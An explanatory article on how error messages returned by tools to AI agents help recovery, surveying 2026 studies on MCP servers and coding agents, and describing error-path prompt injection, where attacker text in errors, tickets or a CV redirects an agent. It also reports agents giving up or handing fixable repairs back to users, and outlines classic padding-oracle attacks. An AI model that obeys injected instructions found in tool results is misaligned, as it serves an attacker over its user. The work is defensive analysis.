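# Error feedback to AI agents: how it aids recovery and how attackers use it

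## What happens when an agent's action fails?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing the next action. The tools are ordinary programs that search a database, edit a file or send an email. Sometimes a call fails because a login has expired, a date has the wrong format or a remote service is down. The program then returns an error message, which the agent uses to work out what to do next. Google Cloud's developer reference treats this as a normal part of how an agent completes a task and considers many of the failures recoverable.

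An error message that explains the failure well can let the agent recover without its user's help. But anyone who can insert text into that message also gains some influence over what the agent does next.

### The agent loop

When a model uses a tool, an application runs it, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for Claude, the company's family of models. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model stops calling tools, usually because it has an answer. The model sees only the tool's description and the results the application returns, not the tool's code.

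A failed call goes through the same loop. Xu and Wu (2026) used a harmless example in their experiments for *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. An agent has to create a support ticket, but the session it opened with the ticket service earlier in the conversation has expired. When it calls `create_ticket`, the tool returns an error: "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." The agent also has a `ticket_login` tool, and the credentials are still in the conversation, so it logs in and repeats the original call, which succeeds. The user may never learn that the first call failed.

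In a conventional program, a programmer would have had to foresee the expired session and write code to handle it. Here the model worked out the repair itself from one English sentence and a list of tools, so the wording of that sentence can matter a lot. When Xu and Wu kept the failure the same and changed only the error text, the share of tasks that the agents rescued changed a great deal.

### The parts of an error text

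An error text can have up to four parts, though many have only one or two. The status or code is a flag or number that marks the kind of failure. The cause statement describes what went wrong, and the next step tells the reader what to do about it. Some messages also contain quoted input, meaning material that the tool repeats from the request or from its own stored data. The ticket example could contain all four:

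| Part | In the ticket example | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Status or code | An error flag, or 401, the web's standard number for missing credentials | The tool's author or the remote service, usually from a fixed list |
| Cause statement | "no authenticated session exists" | The tool's author, or the remote service behind the tool |
| Next step | "Call ticket_login first." | The tool's author, or the remote service behind the tool |
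| Quoted input | The title of the ticket that failed | The agent, or a stranger whose words the agent copied into the title |

The table includes the remote service because many tools are thin layers over one. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Xu and Wu cite a count of 116 official MCP servers in which 88.6% rested fully or partly on existing web interfaces and 92% did little more than wrap such an interface. The company behind the remote service may have written its error messages years ago for human programmers.

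Quoted input is harder to trace to an author. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, from the documentation of MCP's official TypeScript library, gives an example of a tool that looks up notes. When the model requests a note called "drafts", which does not exist, the tool returns 'No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome'. The word "drafts" came from the agent's own request, while "welcome" came from the tool's stored data and is the useful part, because the model can now retry with a name that exists. The programmer chose that name in this example, but anyone using a shared notebook could have chosen it, and the same line of code would pass their words to the model.

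An error message can repeat text that an outsider wrote. Suppose an agent files a ticket for a customer and copies the subject line of the customer's email into the title. If the service rejects the ticket and repeats the title in its error, the agent reads the customer's words inside a message from a tool it has good reason to trust.

### How MCP returns failures

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current MCP specification, divides failures into two types. This version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027.

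A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request or the server. For example, the request may name a tool that does not exist or lack the required structure. The server returns a numbered error instead of a result. A tool execution error means that the tool received the request but could not carry it out, because an outside service failed, an input was out of range or the request broke a business rule. The server then returns an ordinary text result with the `isError` flag set to true. The expired session in the ticket example is a tool execution error. The maintainers give similar advice for expired handles, which are identifiers that a server uses to keep track of something like a shopping basket. The tool should return an execution error that describes the problem, so that the model can create a new handle.

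The application's side of the connection, which MCP calls the client, should pass tool execution errors on to the model. It may also pass on protocol errors, but the maintainers expect these to lead to recovery less often. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript, however, the model never sees protocol errors. The TypeScript library also converts nearly every exception raised by a tool's code into a tool execution error, and the model reads the exception's message. A tool's author can therefore send the model text that they didn't write or even think about.

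A change to the Model Context Protocol specification, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, shows most clearly why the model should see these errors. Its example is a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. The tool's formal description can specify the format of a date but not the rule that it must be in the future. Under the older wording, a server could report a past date as a protocol error, which the client caught and the model never saw. The proposal describes what happened in Cursor, a coding application: given only a day and a month, the model typically chose a date in 2024, then sent the same request three times because it had no information about why it was failing. The change moved every failed check on a tool's inputs into the category of errors that the model sees. The current specification gives an example error message for this case: "Invalid departure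 date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." The message gives the model the current date, which it was missing, without suggesting a next step.

For security, the specification also requires servers to sanitize what their tools return and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. These rules are fairly clear for structured data. A tool can declare in advance that it returns, for instance, a temperature and a humidity, both numbers, and a client can reject anything else. It is much less clear what it means to sanitize an English sentence whose purpose is to change what the reader does next, and the specification leaves that to the server's developer. The TypeScript library also skips the check against the declared format whenever a result carries the error flag, so a tool whose successful results contain only numbers can still send the model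 free text when it fails.

### The official advice on helpful errors

Guides for tool developers recommend putting more information in error messages. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends responses that communicate "specific and actionable improvements" rather than opaque codes or tracebacks, which list where in its code a program failed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* asks developers to include what went wrong and what Claude should try next, and gives "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." as a good example. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends putting the recovery hint in the text because "it is the only thing the model has to work with."

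Xu and Wu object that this advice doesn't consider who can act on the hint. A coding agent with a terminal can run a command, but a chat application that can act only through MCP tools cannot, and the server cannot detect which of them is calling. They collected 3,001 error messages from 150 of the most popular MCP servers on GitHub. Nearly every message stated a cause, and 949 added a next step. Of those steps, 477 were right only under conditions that the server could not observe, such as the caller's permissions or available tools. The mismatch was worst for failed logins, where 62 of 67 next steps required a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. AI coding agents labelled the messages using a written codebook, so the exact counts depend on their judgement, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a share as high as 62 of 67.

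The people who wrote these instructions meant well, and the instructions would have been correct for a human developer, but an agent can still go wrong by following them. Text from an attacker raises a different problem.

### Why an agent can mistake data for instructions

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a tool result, without addressing the agent directly. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge whether CVs meet a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an order rather than as text to assess.

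This is possible because the application combines text from parties who deserve very different degrees of trust. It joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tools into a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network process all of these tokens, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

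David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind.

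Developers can still make the attack harder. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises them to keep all outside content in tool result blocks, because Anthropic trains Claude to be skeptical of instructions there. Because this skepticism is learned, it can fail in a way that a parameterised query cannot. An injected instruction that reaches the model succeeds only if the model follows it, so whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds are separate measurements.

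*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as one of authority. The author of a web page decides what the page contains, and the provider of a tool decides what data it returns, but neither role gives anyone the right to redirect the agent. This rule is awkward to apply to error messages, because one like "Call ticket_login first" is an instruction from a tool's provider that the user would almost certainly want the agent to follow. An agent that refused every instruction it found in an error would lose some of the help that errors offer.

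An error-path injection is an attack in which the attacker's instructions arrive inside an error text. An attacker who controls a tool can write its errors outright, and *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) studied this case with a tool for searching code. An attacker may instead control input that a legitimate tool quotes, such as the tickets and logs that *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists among the places where injected instructions can sit. Or an attacker may control a page that the agent might open to find out what an error means, such as a web page or a GitHub comment, two of the sources that *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) considers. To control a tool, an attacker has to get the agent's owner to connect it or break into one already in use, whereas anyone with an email address may be able to put words into a support ticket. Researchers have documented attacks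 that begin with no more access than an email address.

Anthropic's documentation gives developers two sensible pieces of advice that are hard to reconcile because they concern the same block of text. It tells them to write what Claude should try next into the error that a tool returns. Its guidance on prompt injection tells them not to put their own instructions in tool results, because Claude may ignore them or flag them as a possible attack. The sentence that sends the agent to the login tool reads the same whether the tool's author or somebody else wrote it. MCP doesn't help the model tell the difference, since, as Patel and Pai note, the protocol gives successful results and errors the same trust.

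## How much does detailed feedback help an agent recover?

An application could keep outsiders' words away from the model by reporting only that a call failed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the rest of the error message helps the agent. Several researchers measured this in 2026 and found that it varies widely with the kind of failure. For some failures, an agent does about as well with "Operation failed." as with a full explanation, but for others, whether it completes the task depends largely on one sentence in the message.

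### Feedback from outside the model

Research on this subject began with self-correction, in which a model revises its own answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the work published up to May 2024 and found that much of the early optimism rested on unfair tests. Some experiments used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Others gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a good one for the revision, so part of the improvement came from the prompt. Excluding these experiments, the review found no major study in which a model got better at general tasks merely by criticising itself.

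Models did improve when reliable feedback came from outside, for example from a code interpreter that ran their program and returned the result. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that producing accurate feedback was the hard part, and that models could generally revise their answers once they had it. A tool error is this kind of feedback because the tool can check things the model can't, such as whether a session is open in the earlier ticket service example.

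Even excellent feedback has limits. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten tries at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, a second model with the correct answer and any available worked solution explained the mistake without giving the answer away. On AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised the final score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was 10.6 points.

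All the models still levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. On AIME, the best of them remained 15 to 25 points short after ten tries. The researchers found that for most of the questions the strongest model never solved, the feedback was fine but the model failed to use it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### More detail about a bug

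Researchers can precisely control how much detail compilers and similar programming tools give in their feedback. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) started with ten correct programs in Shplait, a language used in university courses. Its type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects combinations that cannot work, such as adding a number to a list. They made six faulty versions of each program, each with one small change. In one version, they removed a call to a function that measures the height of a tree, so the program tried to subtract a height from the tree itself.

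A coding agent then tried to repair each of the 60 programs with one of four levels of feedback. At the first level, the type checker was off and the agent saw only the results of failed tests, including the output each test expected. The second level gave the two types that conflicted, the third added the place where the checker detected the conflict, and the fourth also listed the other expressions that had led the checker to that place. Each program was run ten times at each level, for a total of 2,400 trials, with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Krishnamurthi and Flatt later repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger commercial model, and then once more after replacing each name in the programs with two meaningless letters.

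| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and one location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Types and all related expressions | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

The most detailed message raised the smaller model's share of repaired programs by 19 percentage points compared with test results alone. When the agent succeeded, it nearly always did so with its first edit, so the detail seems to have helped it guess correctly at the start rather than improve over several rounds. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that a type error points to the cause of a problem, while a failed test shows only a symptom that the agent has to trace back to its cause.

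The effect of longer messages varied a lot around these averages. On the program for balanced search trees, the agent succeeded in 44 of 60 trials with the conflicting types alone and in 29 with each of the longer messages. For one fault in that program, the agent succeeded in all ten runs with the single location but in only two with the full list of expressions. On the program for queues, the full list raised success from 6 trials to 20. Krishnamurthi and Flatt had expected that detail might sometimes lead an agent to the wrong part of a program. This may have happened with the search trees, although they didn't analyse the individual cases.

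Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve, since it repaired 92.8% of the programs from test results alone. The version with meaningless names was harder for it, and there its repair rate was almost nine percentage points lower with the conflicting types than with the test results. This may be because expected outputs give some idea of what a program is for, while a clash between two types with meaningless names gives hardly any. The model could often work out the purpose anyway. Its output mentioned Dijkstra's algorithm and AVL trees, although neither name appeared in the code.

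Krishnamurthi and Flatt call their results preliminary. Every program contained one deliberate fault, and every agent's prompt described it as a type error, which favors agents that read type errors over agents that read test results. Because of a bug in their software, the message with only the conflicting types sometimes included a location too. The comparison among the three kinds of type error message is more convincing than the comparison with tests, because the three differ only in length. In all ten Qwen runs, the agent did at least as well overall with the longer messages as with the shorter ones.

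### Feedback against a fresh attempt

An agent that fails, reads the error message and then succeeds may have succeeded because of the message or just because it tried again. Kamoi and colleagues had complained that few studies checked this by comparing the results with independent attempts that used the same amount of effort. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison, and the independent attempts did surprisingly well in both.

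*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on short Python problems. The study kept only the 290 model-problem pairs in which the model had already failed eight times. Each model then got four more attempts under each of five conditions. When feedback was given, it listed up to six failed test cases with their inputs and expected outputs. The study also used a placebo, a list with the same number of bullet points but only general advice about requirements.

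| What the model saw besides the problem | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the failed test cases | 26 |
| The failed test cases | 15 |
| Its failed program and the placebo | 11 |
| Its failed program | 8 |

The content of the feedback mattered in the first sample, where 22 pairs were solved only with the real test cases and 7 only with the placebo. But seeing their own failed programs had set the models back so far that the real test cases only returned them to where they would have been with no feedback. The programs also made the prompts about three times as long, and İşcan could not separate the effect of the code from the effect of the length. In a second sample of 60 pairs, the placebo did better than the real test cases, so the evidence that the content of the test cases helped is fairly weak.

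Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested a different kind of help, fault localization, on larger models, of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Fault localization uses test results to estimate which lines of a program contain the mistake. If N<sub>f</sub> tests fail, and n<sub>f</sub> failing tests and n<sub>p</sub> passing tests run a given line, the line's score is n<sub>f</sub> / √(N<sub>f</sub> × (n<sub>f</sub> + n<sub>p</sub>)). A line scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does. Jha had the models rewrite the highest-scoring lines, rewrite an equally long stretch chosen at random, or write a new solution without seeing the old one, with 16 attempts at each.

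Across the three main models, 10.1% of the fresh solutions were correct, compared with 4.3% of the targeted edits and 1.1% of the random ones. Fresh solutions were clearly better for two of these models and for a fourth that Jha added later, but there was no clear difference for the remaining main model, Google's Gemma 4. In nearly half of the targeted edits, the model restored exactly the lines Jha had removed. The surrounding code seems to have led it to repeat its mistake, much as the failed programs did in İşcan's experiment. A targeted edit took about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh solution, but 16 targeted edits together still solved fewer problems than one fresh solution.

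Of 488 faulty programs, 212 passed every test visible to users and failed only hidden ones, so the models had no error to read. The visible tests were enough to locate a likely fault in only 44 cases. Jha got most of his results by locating faults with a stronger set of tests, which an agent wouldn't have in ordinary use.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to agents that use tools. Small models often can't do much with feedback, even when it is correct. When Jha tried models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, about two-thirds of their edited programs were not valid Python. İşcan tested each model on problems it had failed eight times, so the models may have lacked the ability to solve them even with feedback. Jha's method used the tests to choose where the model should edit but didn't show it the test results, so his comparison is more about a repair technique than about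 error messages.

The tasks differ too. Someone who wants a short Python function can easily throw away a bad one and ask for another. An agent halfway through a customer's request may already have sent an email or placed an order, and starting again would repeat those actions. Retrying also helps only if the result might change. For example, an expired session rejects every call until the agent logs in.

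Some evidence suggests that detailed feedback helps. Jha cites an August 2026 study by Luan and colleagues of systems with several cooperating agents, which restarted 536 failed runs, each from an earlier point. Intervening on the symptoms of the failure repaired 20.15% of the runs, compared with 6.90% for plain rerunning, which is the opposite of Jha's own result.

### When the cause lies outside the agent's call

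Xu and Wu tested error messages on agents that call tools and also surveyed MCP servers. In the survey, they found unsuitable next steps most often in messages about credentials, permissions and rate limits (caps on how many requests a service accepts in a given period). Of 209 such messages, 128 included a next step, and 93 of those steps required something that an agent restricted to MCP tools cannot do. Two-thirds of the next steps for rate limits were to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

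To test how such messages affect agents, Xu and Wu took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of how well models use tools. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail and saved the state of the simulated services, so that an agent could continue from the same point with different error texts. The 168 scenarios covered seven types of failure, with 24 scenarios for each. The agents had their tools but no terminal, browser or clock. An agent counted as having recovered if every service ended up in the state that the correct calls would have produced.

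Each scenario had six error texts. One was only "Operation failed." and another stated the true cause. The other four gave the cause and a next step. Two of these gave a correct step, worded differently. Another gave a wrong step that the agent could carry out, such as closing the ticket it was trying to create, and the last gave a step that required something the agent did not have, such as a terminal. Five OpenAI models each continued from every text three times, for a total of 15,120 trials. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent recovered, averaged over the models.

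| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Unavailable step | Wrong but possible step | Correct step, first wording | Correct step, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 45 | 81 | 84 | 84 |
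| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 8 | 66 | 6 | 88 |

In the top four rows, the agent's own call was wrong. The wording of the error hardly mattered in these cases, and even a message that suggested a misleading next step did no harm. An agent that enters "40 gallons" in a fuel-buying tool that expects a number can see the mistake by rereading its call.

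This probably holds only when the agent already has the information it needs. In the earlier flight-booking example, the mistake was also in the agent's own call, but the agent couldn't correct it without knowing the current date. In Xu and Wu's scenarios, the correct amount or the name of the right resource was already in the conversation or the tool descriptions.

The bottom three rows show failures that an agent can't identify by looking at its own call. On a missing permission, no agent recovered unless the message gave a correct next step. The session in these scenarios was still logged in, but the service rejected one tool until the agent logged in again. An agent could hardly have guessed this from a refusal. Outside the laboratory, a refusal usually means that the user isn't allowed to do something, and an agent shouldn't look for a way round it. The 0% in this row therefore partly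 reflects agents behaving sensibly.

The rate-limit row shows most clearly that more information is not always better. With the bare notice "Operation failed.", agents recovered in 59% of trials, often by just making the call again. When the error gave the true cause, they recovered in only 5%, because they understood that they had reached a limit and stopped. Adding "Wait before retrying." hardly changed this, since an agent without a clock cannot wait and then continue. After that message, agents made an average of 0.37 tool calls per trial, so most made none.

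However, Xu and Wu's simulated service accepted the repeated call at once. A real service might have rejected it, and an agent that kept calling could have made matters worse. As Xu and Wu point out, web standards treat a rate limit as a reason to hold back, so the agents that stopped were following convention. The experiment shows that telling agents the cause made them give up, but it doesn't show that an agent with less information would do better against a real limit.

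### Literal compliance

When credentials had expired, the agents had everything they needed to log in again, as in the ticket example. When the error message gave only the cause, they logged in and finished the task in 82% of trials. When it added "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", a terminal command that Xu and Wu took from a real server, recovery fell to 45%. They call this literal compliance, where an agent reads a step it can't carry out and gives up, even though it could have fixed the problem with its own tools.

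The effect differed greatly between models:

| Model | Recovery with cause only | With the terminal command added | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, did about as well as GPT-5.5 when given only the cause, but it failed to make the repair in 68 of 72 trials when given the command. In 48 of these, it left the repair to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in again.

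Xu and Wu connect this with advice that OpenAI and Anthropic give to developers. Both companies say their newest models give more weight to written instructions, and OpenAI adds that GPT-6 Astra may hand work back to the user sooner than earlier models did. A newer model may therefore stop at a step that makes no sense for it, while an older one may skip the step and do what the task needs. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it directly. GPT-6 Luna, from the same generation as Astra, lost only 26 points, so size or general ability must matter as well as age.

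Each figure in the table comes from only 24 scenarios, so the estimates are rough. The difference between Astra's loss and GPT-5.5's was 51 points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 72, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is uncertain. Xu and Wu tested only OpenAI's models, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini would behave the same way.

A wrong step did much less damage when the agent could carry it out. On expired credentials, "Call close_ticket first." did one point worse than the cause alone, and the terminal command did 37 points worse. An agent that tries a useless step gets another result and can change course, while one that hands the task to the user has ended its turn. These results concern honest mistakes in error messages. When an attacker writes the step, carrying it out even once may cause harm, and other researchers have tested that case.

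### Two ways to repair the message

People who write MCP servers can replace a step meant for a human developer with a call to one of the server's own tools, which every caller can make. When Xu and Wu replaced the terminal command with "Call ticket_login first.", recovery from expired credentials rose from 45% to 84%. For rate limits, they replaced "Wait before retrying." with an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat a named call. Recovery rose from 6% to 88%, with about one extra tool call.

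For rate limits, the instruction to make a call at all seems to have been what mattered. Agents recovered in 66% of trials even when the message named the wrong tool, because they repeated the call that had failed. They had no way to wait a few seconds, so the 88% again depends on a simulated service that didn't require a wait. With a short limit, the time a model takes to write its next call could be enough.

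People who build agents usually can't rewrite the error messages from other people's servers, so Xu and Wu tested a filter they could use instead. Before the agent saw an error, GPT-6 Luna received it with a short prompt to delete every sentence about what to do next and keep every sentence about what had gone wrong. It reduced all 96 test texts to exactly the cause statement. In a further 1,440 trials, filtering out the terminal command brought recovery back up to 82%, the same as for the cause alone. Filtering out a correct step made almost no difference, since these agents could already work out the repair from the cause.

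The filter was less precise on real messages. In 764 of the survey's messages, the next step could be separated from the cause. The filter removed the step from 752 of these, but left everything else unchanged in only 548. Running it on all 949 messages with a next step cost nine US cents.

The filter suits expired credentials much better than the other two failures. When the problem was a missing permission or a rate limit, agents that saw only the cause hardly ever recovered, so deleting a good next step would usually prevent recovery. The filter also removes good and bad advice alike, whoever wrote it, although Xu and Wu tried it only on messages that people had written in good faith.

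### When the failure is permanent

A good error message can't help if no repair exists. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents cope with the failures that real MCP servers produce. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and used a language model to classify the reported problems. Explicit errors made up about 70% of the classified failures, and most of the rest were wrong results that looked normal or calls that never returned. More than nine in ten failures were permanent, so the call would keep failing until somebody fixed the server. People are more likely to report a fault that persists, so the researchers treat this mixture as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday conditions.

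They then used a program placed between agents and their tools to produce faults in these proportions. Two open OpenAI models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest difference either way.

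Most of this loss has little to do with how well the agents read errors, because in the typical run one permanent fault affected every tool call and left the agent with no working tool. The agents' responses are better evidence of how well they read errors. They kept looking for a mistake in their own request. In one run, where all three tools denied access, the agent wrote "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop." and then carried on until it ran out of turns. In another, an agent called the same broken tool twelve times in a row. Iannillo and colleagues examined the written reasoning of the larger model in one framework and found no case in which it correctly worked out whether a failure was permanent or temporary.

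Xu and Wu's agents made the opposite mistake and stopped at a rate limit that a second call would have cleared. The models and messages were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but in both cases the agent lacked information about whether trying again could work. Neither a bare "access denied" nor an accurate statement that the agent has reached a limit provides that information.

All three frameworks passed the error text to the model and let the model decide whether to retry. One added the text to a running record that another model call might later shorten, and the other two returned it as an ordinary tool result. Agents in LangChain held up somewhat better than the rest, which might reflect how LangChain handles errors, though the researchers describe the evidence as suggestive. The LangChain agents also made fewer tool calls than agents in one of the other frameworks, so they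 met fewer faults.

About a fifth of the faults in the mixture were silent, meaning the tool returned wrong or damaged data as though the call had succeeded. These faults produced no error text to improve, as with Jha's programs that passed every visible test.

### Recovery without an error message

Agents also notice and fix many mistakes without any error text. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop applications through their ordinary interfaces, and found 1,403 errors of many kinds. The agents recovered from 725 without outside help. In one recording, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA", the code for Seattle, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and soon returned to its search.

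The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one error took 78 steps to fix. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some of that difference may arise simply because agents repeatedly solve the kinds of problem they are good at.

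Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the recordings in which they fixed all their errors. They completed it in 18.0% of those in which they fixed only some, slightly less often than when they fixed none. This is a correlation, and easy tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely. Still, a high recovery rate for single errors may not mean that more tasks succeed, because one unfixed error can undo the benefit of fixing the rest.

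Since agents recover from about half of their mistakes just by carrying on, a study that only counts recoveries after detailed error messages will overstate how much the messages helped. Xu and Wu avoided this by comparing different messages from the same saved state. Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover alone. It beat the existing methods they compared it with, but they did not test whether intervening based on its predictions would help.

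### Which parts of a message help

Comparing the columns of Xu and Wu's table shows that the effects of stating the cause and giving a next step depend on the type of error. For expired credentials, stating the true cause raises recovery by 21 points over "Operation failed.", and adding a correct next step raises it by only 2 more. For a missing permission, stating the cause makes no difference, but naming the login tool raises recovery by 53 points. For a rate limit, stating the cause lowers recovery by 54 points, and adding the call to repeat then raises it by 83. When the agent's own call is at fault and the agent already has the right information, neither part changes recovery by more than about four points.

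Stating the cause of an error seems to help most when the cause has one obvious fix, such as calling the login tool after a session expires. Suggesting a next step helps when the agent could reasonably either retry or stop after learning the cause. A suggested step that the agent cannot carry out may be worse than none.

Faulty programs fit this pattern less neatly, because detail still helps even though the agent can see the whole mistake. The programs in Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment ran from 54 to 113 lines, so there was more to check than in a tool call, which has only a few inputs. Knowing which types conflict and where narrows the search, at least for a model that would otherwise struggle to find the fault.

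In most of these cases, the useful part of the message is short: a tool name, the call to repeat, a line number or today's date. A server can usually supply these from its own tool list or clock, without free text from an outsider, and some designs for safer recovery signals rely on this.

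## What did earlier attacks on error messages exploit, and how were they fixed?

Attackers exploited error messages long before language models could read them. In most of the older attacks, the attacker caused errors on purpose and learned secrets from the replies. In others, the attacker inserted false entries into a log, a program's record of events, and misled whoever read it later. Software engineers have had decades to develop remedies for both problems and learn which ones work. Some of these also protect agents, but the most common one, making error messages vague, removes information that an agent may need to recover.

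### How a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret

An error oracle is a system that an attacker can query to learn about something secret from its errors. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper, *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, described one in SSL, the protocol protecting web traffic at the time. A browser connecting to a server could choose a random secret and encrypt it with RSA, a cipher that lets anyone encrypt a message with the server's public key but lets only the server decrypt it. Both sides then derived the keys for their connection from this secret.

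Before encrypting the secret, the browser added padding, filler that brings a short message up to a fixed length. The PKCS #1 standard required the padded message to start with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random bytes other than 0, then a 0 to mark the end of the padding, and finally the secret. The server decrypted the message and, if the format was wrong, sent an error and closed the connection.

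That error revealed only one bit of information, but attackers could use it because anyone can alter an RSA message to multiply the hidden number by a factor of their choice, without knowing the number. If the server accepted the altered message, the product started with 0 and 2, which placed it within a narrow range. An attacker who had recorded someone else's encrypted secret could send many altered versions and use the acceptances to rule out possible values of the original until only one remained.

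A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding a number of about 1,000 bits takes at least about 1,000 answers. Bleichenbacher's attack needed many more because most altered messages failed the check, and a failure ruled out very little. A random message could have as little as one chance in 360,000 of passing. He estimated that with a 1,024-bit key, the attack would take about a million attempts. In tests on his own stand-in for a server, it took between 300,000 and 2 million.

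Cryptographers had often regarded these attacks as theoretical because they assumed the attacker would need complete decryptions of chosen messages. Bleichenbacher showed that an ordinary error was enough. SSL required the client to prove that it knew the secret, but only at the end of the exchange, after the attacker had already seen whether the server returned an error.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) described a similar weakness in the use of block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks with a key that both sides share. If a message doesn't fill its last block, the sender fills the gap with padding bytes that each give the gap's length, so a gap of three bytes is filled with 3, 3, 3. The receiver checks this padding after decryption and may report an error if it is wrong. An attacker can alter the encrypted data so that the result of the check depends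 on only one unknown byte.

A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 256 tries to find each byte, and 128 on average. The oracle confirms each byte separately, so the total is the sum of the tries for each one. Vaudenay's example was a block of 8 bytes, which takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 tries on average. A block of 16 bytes, a common size today, takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096. Guessing all 16 bytes at once would involve 256<sup>16</sup>, or 2<sup>128</sup>, possibilities.

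How much an attacker gained in practice depended on what the receiver did after an error. TLS, the successor to SSL, ended the session when the padding was wrong, so an attacker had only one chance in 256 of learning a byte before the connection closed. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent the error unencrypted as a warning and usually kept the session open, which was ideal for the attack. Under IPsec, which protects internet traffic, the receiver discarded the message and logged the error without replying. Vaudenay considered even this risky, because an attacker might infer from the receiver's inactivity that the message had failed.

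### Why it was hard to make errors identical

The obvious fix is to return the same error for every fault, so that an attacker can't tell bad padding from any other problem. Bleichenbacher reported that Hal Finney had checked three SSL servers for this. One verified only the padding format. Another also checked the length and version number but sent different errors for different faults, which still allowed the attack. Only the third did not reveal whether the padding was valid.

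Identical error messages aren't enough if the server's behavior differs. Bleichenbacher pointed out that a server may reject a badly padded message at once but spend time checking the signature on a well-padded one before rejecting it. An attacker could then tell the two apart by timing the responses.

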